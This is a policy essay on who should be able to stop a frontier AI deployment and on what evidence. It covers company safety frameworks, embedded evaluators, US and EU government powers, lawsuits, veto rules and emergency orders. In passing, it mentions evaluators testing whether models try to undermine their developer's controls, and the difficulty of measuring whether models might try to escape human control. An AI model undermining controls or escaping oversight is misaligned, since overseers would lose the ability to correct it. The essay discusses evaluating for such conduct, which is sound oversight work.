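The hardest problem is that if a rough account is enough for a catastrophic danger from deployment, it should also be enough for a harm of that size from stopping. Someone who fears that a halt will help one company gain permanent power over everyone else is also describing an irreversible harm from a highly capable model. Accepting rough accounts for both would let both advisers again fill their calculations with effects that could favor either decision.

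Requiring more detail for longer halts would partly solve this problem. A one-month pause to run a particular test is unlikely to give anyone permanent power, so a rough account of the danger may be enough to justify it. A halt of several years leaves far more time both for such effects to develop and for people to investigate the danger. Anyone who wants to extend a halt should therefore have to describe the danger in more detail at each renewal, however capable the model is.

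## Who should be able to stop a deployment, and on what evidence?

If renewing a halt requires a more detailed case each time, someone other than the person who ordered the halt should judge that case. Developers, governments, courts and independent evaluators could all be involved, but they have different information and different incentives that could bias their judgment.

| Who decides | What they know | What they may gain | How their mistakes get corrected |
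|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Most about the model, its tests and its users | Sales and a lead over rivals from a release; less blame from a halt | The developer can lift its own halt in a day, but can undo a release only while it controls the weights |
| Government | Intelligence about attackers, and sometimes tests of several companies' models | Officials who halt a model avoid blame for a disaster, and may use a halt to punish or favour a company | Courts, legislatures and elections, often slowly |
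| Court | What the parties present | Little either way | Appeal to a higher court |
| Independent evaluator | What the developer lets it see | A reputation for finding faults, but also continued access, which a harsh verdict could endanger | Other researchers, if they can see the evidence |

### What developers have promised

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will find and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the halting rule such a policy should contain. The developer chooses a measurable sign of danger and states how well its protections must work once that sign appears. If it cannot meet that standard, it pauses development or deployment until it can. For the water model, the sign might be that testers find unknown flaws in pump controllers, and the required protection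 might be a filter that skilled attackers fail to defeat in 500 hours.

OpenAI follows much of this structure in its rules for "high" and "critical" models, while Anthropic's promises to delay depend partly on its rivals. Each company judges for itself whether it has met its conditions.

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have received 54%, so most companies could have done much better by adopting measures already in other companies' frameworks.

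Most companies used vague phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without a defined limit, an outsider can't tell when a company has broken its promise to keep risk acceptable. Internal auditors might notice, but seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving them.

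These grades measure only companies' written policies. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily, and a company with a much stricter policy could ignore that policy. The wording still matters because laws now refer to it. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a company that promised only to consider a pause would be unlikely to violate that promise by continuing.

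### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can check a developer's judgement only with access to what the developer knows. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get access like an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

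METR published its first large study under these terms on 5 November. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

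According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

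The access still led to a conclusion that Anthropic had not stated itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements the company signed with four evaluators in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

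| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
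| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

In September, Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers say OpenAI's new programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators. He quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

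Evaluators' dependence on AI companies for money and goodwill is a further problem. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for its study, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need to maintain good working relationships with companies influenced the design of an earlier project, including a "silent exit option" for participants. An evaluator that could block a release worth billions would face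 far more pressure.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only a verdict. Rival companies could then copy safety measures that work, scientists with no stake in faster development could join the argument, and everyone could judge how good the evaluator was.

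On that view, giving evaluators a veto now would give legal force to judgements that few people can check. Evaluators could instead have the power to demand an answer. If METR reported that a model had crossed a threshold, for example, the developer would have to respond publicly before releasing it.

### What governments can do now

The US has no general licensing law for AI models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking skills. The order also told them to create a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The framework gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

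Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as voluntary.

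The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and objects mainly to the secrecy. Because officials completed the framework in early August without publishing it, they could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's without anyone being able to compare the reasons. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the questions still open in October, including which models the framework covers and who has seen it.

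The legal basis is also weak. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a Harvard Law Review blog essay points out that the answers a model might give do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that such potential access is not a release. The department could have controlled the model itself by adding it to a list of restricted items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have created an entry for model weights. According to Just Security, courts would quickly block mandatory licensing with no plausible basis in a statute. Even so, a weak legal basis does not prevent a halt of a few weeks, which can end before a court rules.

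The European Commission has clearer authority. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Restricting market access can protect Europeans from a model, but attackers elsewhere could still use it against European systems.

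New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works mainly through disclosure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The Act doesn't give the state power to approve models before release or order them off the market. An incident report could still help whoever has that power, because it may be the first sign that a harm pathway is real.

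### What courts can do

A judge hears both sides, gives reasons, can be overruled on appeal, and usually gains nothing from either outcome. But courts are slow, depend on what the parties present, and rarely have technical staff of their own.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

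Those warnings make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But the warnings don't specify which model would cause a catastrophe or how, so a judge would have little basis for deciding which systems to stop and when to let work resume. The request is close to a general pause, imposed by one court on five companies. In a suit against a single release, with test results showing how much the model adds to the risk, the judge would have a narrower question to decide, and expert witnesses could help answer it.

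Anthropic has proposed a larger role for courts. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause overriding some state laws because the wording was not precise enough.

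If a court could halt a deployment only when an attack was imminent, it might act too late. A model might give someone the missing step for a biological weapon in one afternoon, while building the weapon took two years. The court would have to refuse a halt until after the model had helped. It would make more sense to ask whether the last chance to prevent the harm would soon pass. For a developer about to publish a model's weights, that chance ends at publication, however distant the attack may be.

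### When any one party can act alone

Suppose five companies have the same dangerous model, all five want to do what is best for the world, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the model safe. The model will be released if the most optimistic company judges it safe, whatever the other four conclude. If the companies' errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

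When enough people are each able to act alone, somebody's honest estimate of the action's value will be too favourable. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, though nobody in the group is selfish or unusually careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) therefore suggests that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than they would be if they relied only on their own judgement, for instance by going along with the majority.

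The opposite problem arises when any one of several parties can stop a release, because the most pessimistic one decides for everyone. If five authorities each have a veto and an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, they will stop 41% of safe models. The table compares these rules with two that require some agreement.

| Rule for five independent parties | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of halting a safe model |
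|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any one can halt | 0.001% | 41% |
| Any two together can halt | 0.05% | 8% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Letting any one party veto a deployment is the safest rule against catastrophe, but it causes many mistaken halts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Compared with a single veto, requiring two parties to agree to a halt would avoid about 325 mistaken halts and add 0.0045 mistaken releases. The single veto is then the better rule only if a mistaken release is at least 72,000 times as bad as a mistaken halt. That could be true if the release might end civilisation and the halt lasts a week, but it is unlikely if the halt lasts for years or the danger is a moderately serious cyberattack.

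The errors are rarely independent. If all five authorities rely on the same report from the developer, a flaw in that report can mislead all of them. If they always made the same mistakes, every rule in the table would have a 10% error rate in both directions, and four of the five authorities would add nothing. An evaluator that runs its own tests is therefore more useful than several that review the developer's tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

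The two curses can also occur together. Several governments may each be able to stop a cautious company that keeps its model on its own servers, while any of a dozen other developers can publish weights that no government can recall. Giving more parties a veto over the cautious company would not stop the other developers from publishing.

One way to keep the speed of a single veto is to let any authorised party start a short halt, but require a second party to confirm it before it can be extended. With the same error rates, 41% of safe models would be interrupted briefly, but only 8% would be halted for longer.

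### How much proof, and from whom?

In most civil cases, American courts require a party to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Some cases require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. All of these standards are too demanding to apply sensibly to the chance of the catastrophe itself. In the earlier expected value example, the full halt became worthwhile once the monthly chance of disaster passed 1 in 15,000. A court that waited until the disaster was more likely than not would be using a threshold 7,500 times as high.

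The standards work better for the individual facts in a harm pathway. A court can ask whether it is more likely than not that the water model finds flaws that free tools miss, or that the filter fails against a skilled attacker. It can then decide separately whether the remaining chance of disaster justifies the losses from a halt. Separate findings also make an appeal more useful, because the developer can challenge a particular one with a new test.

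The legal burden of proof can fall on different sides for different questions. The developer should have to hand over its logs and test results, and a decision-maker could assume the worst about any results it refused to share. The party that wants the halt should have to show which step toward catastrophe the halt would prevent and why a milder measure would not be enough. Otherwise, a government could demand that the developer refute dangers that nobody had described.

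Before release, few people depend on a model, so it is reasonable to ask the developer to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 was less disruptive than the June suspension partly because customers had not yet begun to use the model. After release, whoever wants to withdraw a model should usually have to show what has changed, such as a new jailbreak or an incident. But this shift in the burden of proof gives developers a reason to release before anyone has finished testing. A company that withheld test results before launch should not benefit from the lighter burden afterwards.

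### Reasons, time limits and a way back

The June letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger, but Anthropic still agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order the worst version of licensing because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds.

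With written reasons, Anthropic would have known which fault to repair, and outside experts could have checked the claim. Written reasons also make it harder for officials to change their justification later. If the reasons contain secrets, the government can publish a summary and give the full version to a judge.

A time limit on a halt means that officials must return with better evidence or the deployment resumes, whereas without a limit they can keep the halt in place by doing nothing, and the developer must persuade them to lift it. A developer might withhold data until the limit expires, so any time it spends failing to answer a reasonable request should not count toward the limit.

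The order should also state a testable condition for ending the halt, because a condition such as "when the model is safe" leaves the decision to whoever is in office. Some conditions should concern the danger rather than the developer. For example, if utilities need to repair 50 flaws before the water model returns, the order should name who will make the repairs, because the developer cannot.

American free speech law already contains a similar procedure. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before anyone could show them. The Supreme Court ruled that the censor had to bear the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court decision had to be brief, and that the court had to decide promptly. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that a licensing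 system should include First Amendment protections regardless. An unsafe model can do more damage than a film, which may justify a longer initial halt, but a developer facing an unexplained ban needs a prompt hearing for much the same reason a film exhibitor does.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would make some halts easier, because officials would no longer have to stretch export rules to cover them. It would also give future presidents a power that is hard to take back.

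### The case for acting first

Some dangers may leave too little time for procedure. If attackers are using a jailbreak to shut down hospitals, many people could die during a week spent preparing written reasons. Publishing the reasons could also teach more people the technique. Advance notice is risky too, since a developer that expects an order might publish the weights before it arrives, and an employee might leak them. Officials may also know from an intelligence source that an attack is close and be unable to explain this without exposing the source.

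These are good reasons to act before a hearing, but not to skip the hearing altogether. Courts already issue emergency orders without hearing the other side. Under Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, such an order must describe the injury, state why it would be irreparable and explain why the court gave no notice. It expires within 14 days unless the court extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer period. A judge can write a page of reasons in an hour and keep sensitive details under seal.

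Export orders do not follow that rule. If the June suspension had followed it, the government could still have acted just as quickly on the first night. It would then have needed to justify an extension in the second week, while Fable 5 was still offline and before the two sides had agreed on a fix. Officials could have shown a judge the NSA's finding in private, and Anthropic could have presented its tests of weaker models.

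Even in an emergency, the evidence required should depend on how easily officials can reverse the order. A single credible report may justify suspending a hosted model for three days, but not destroying the model or disconnecting a hospital that has no substitute for it. Officials have the best reason to act first and explain afterwards when a developer is about to publish a model's weights.
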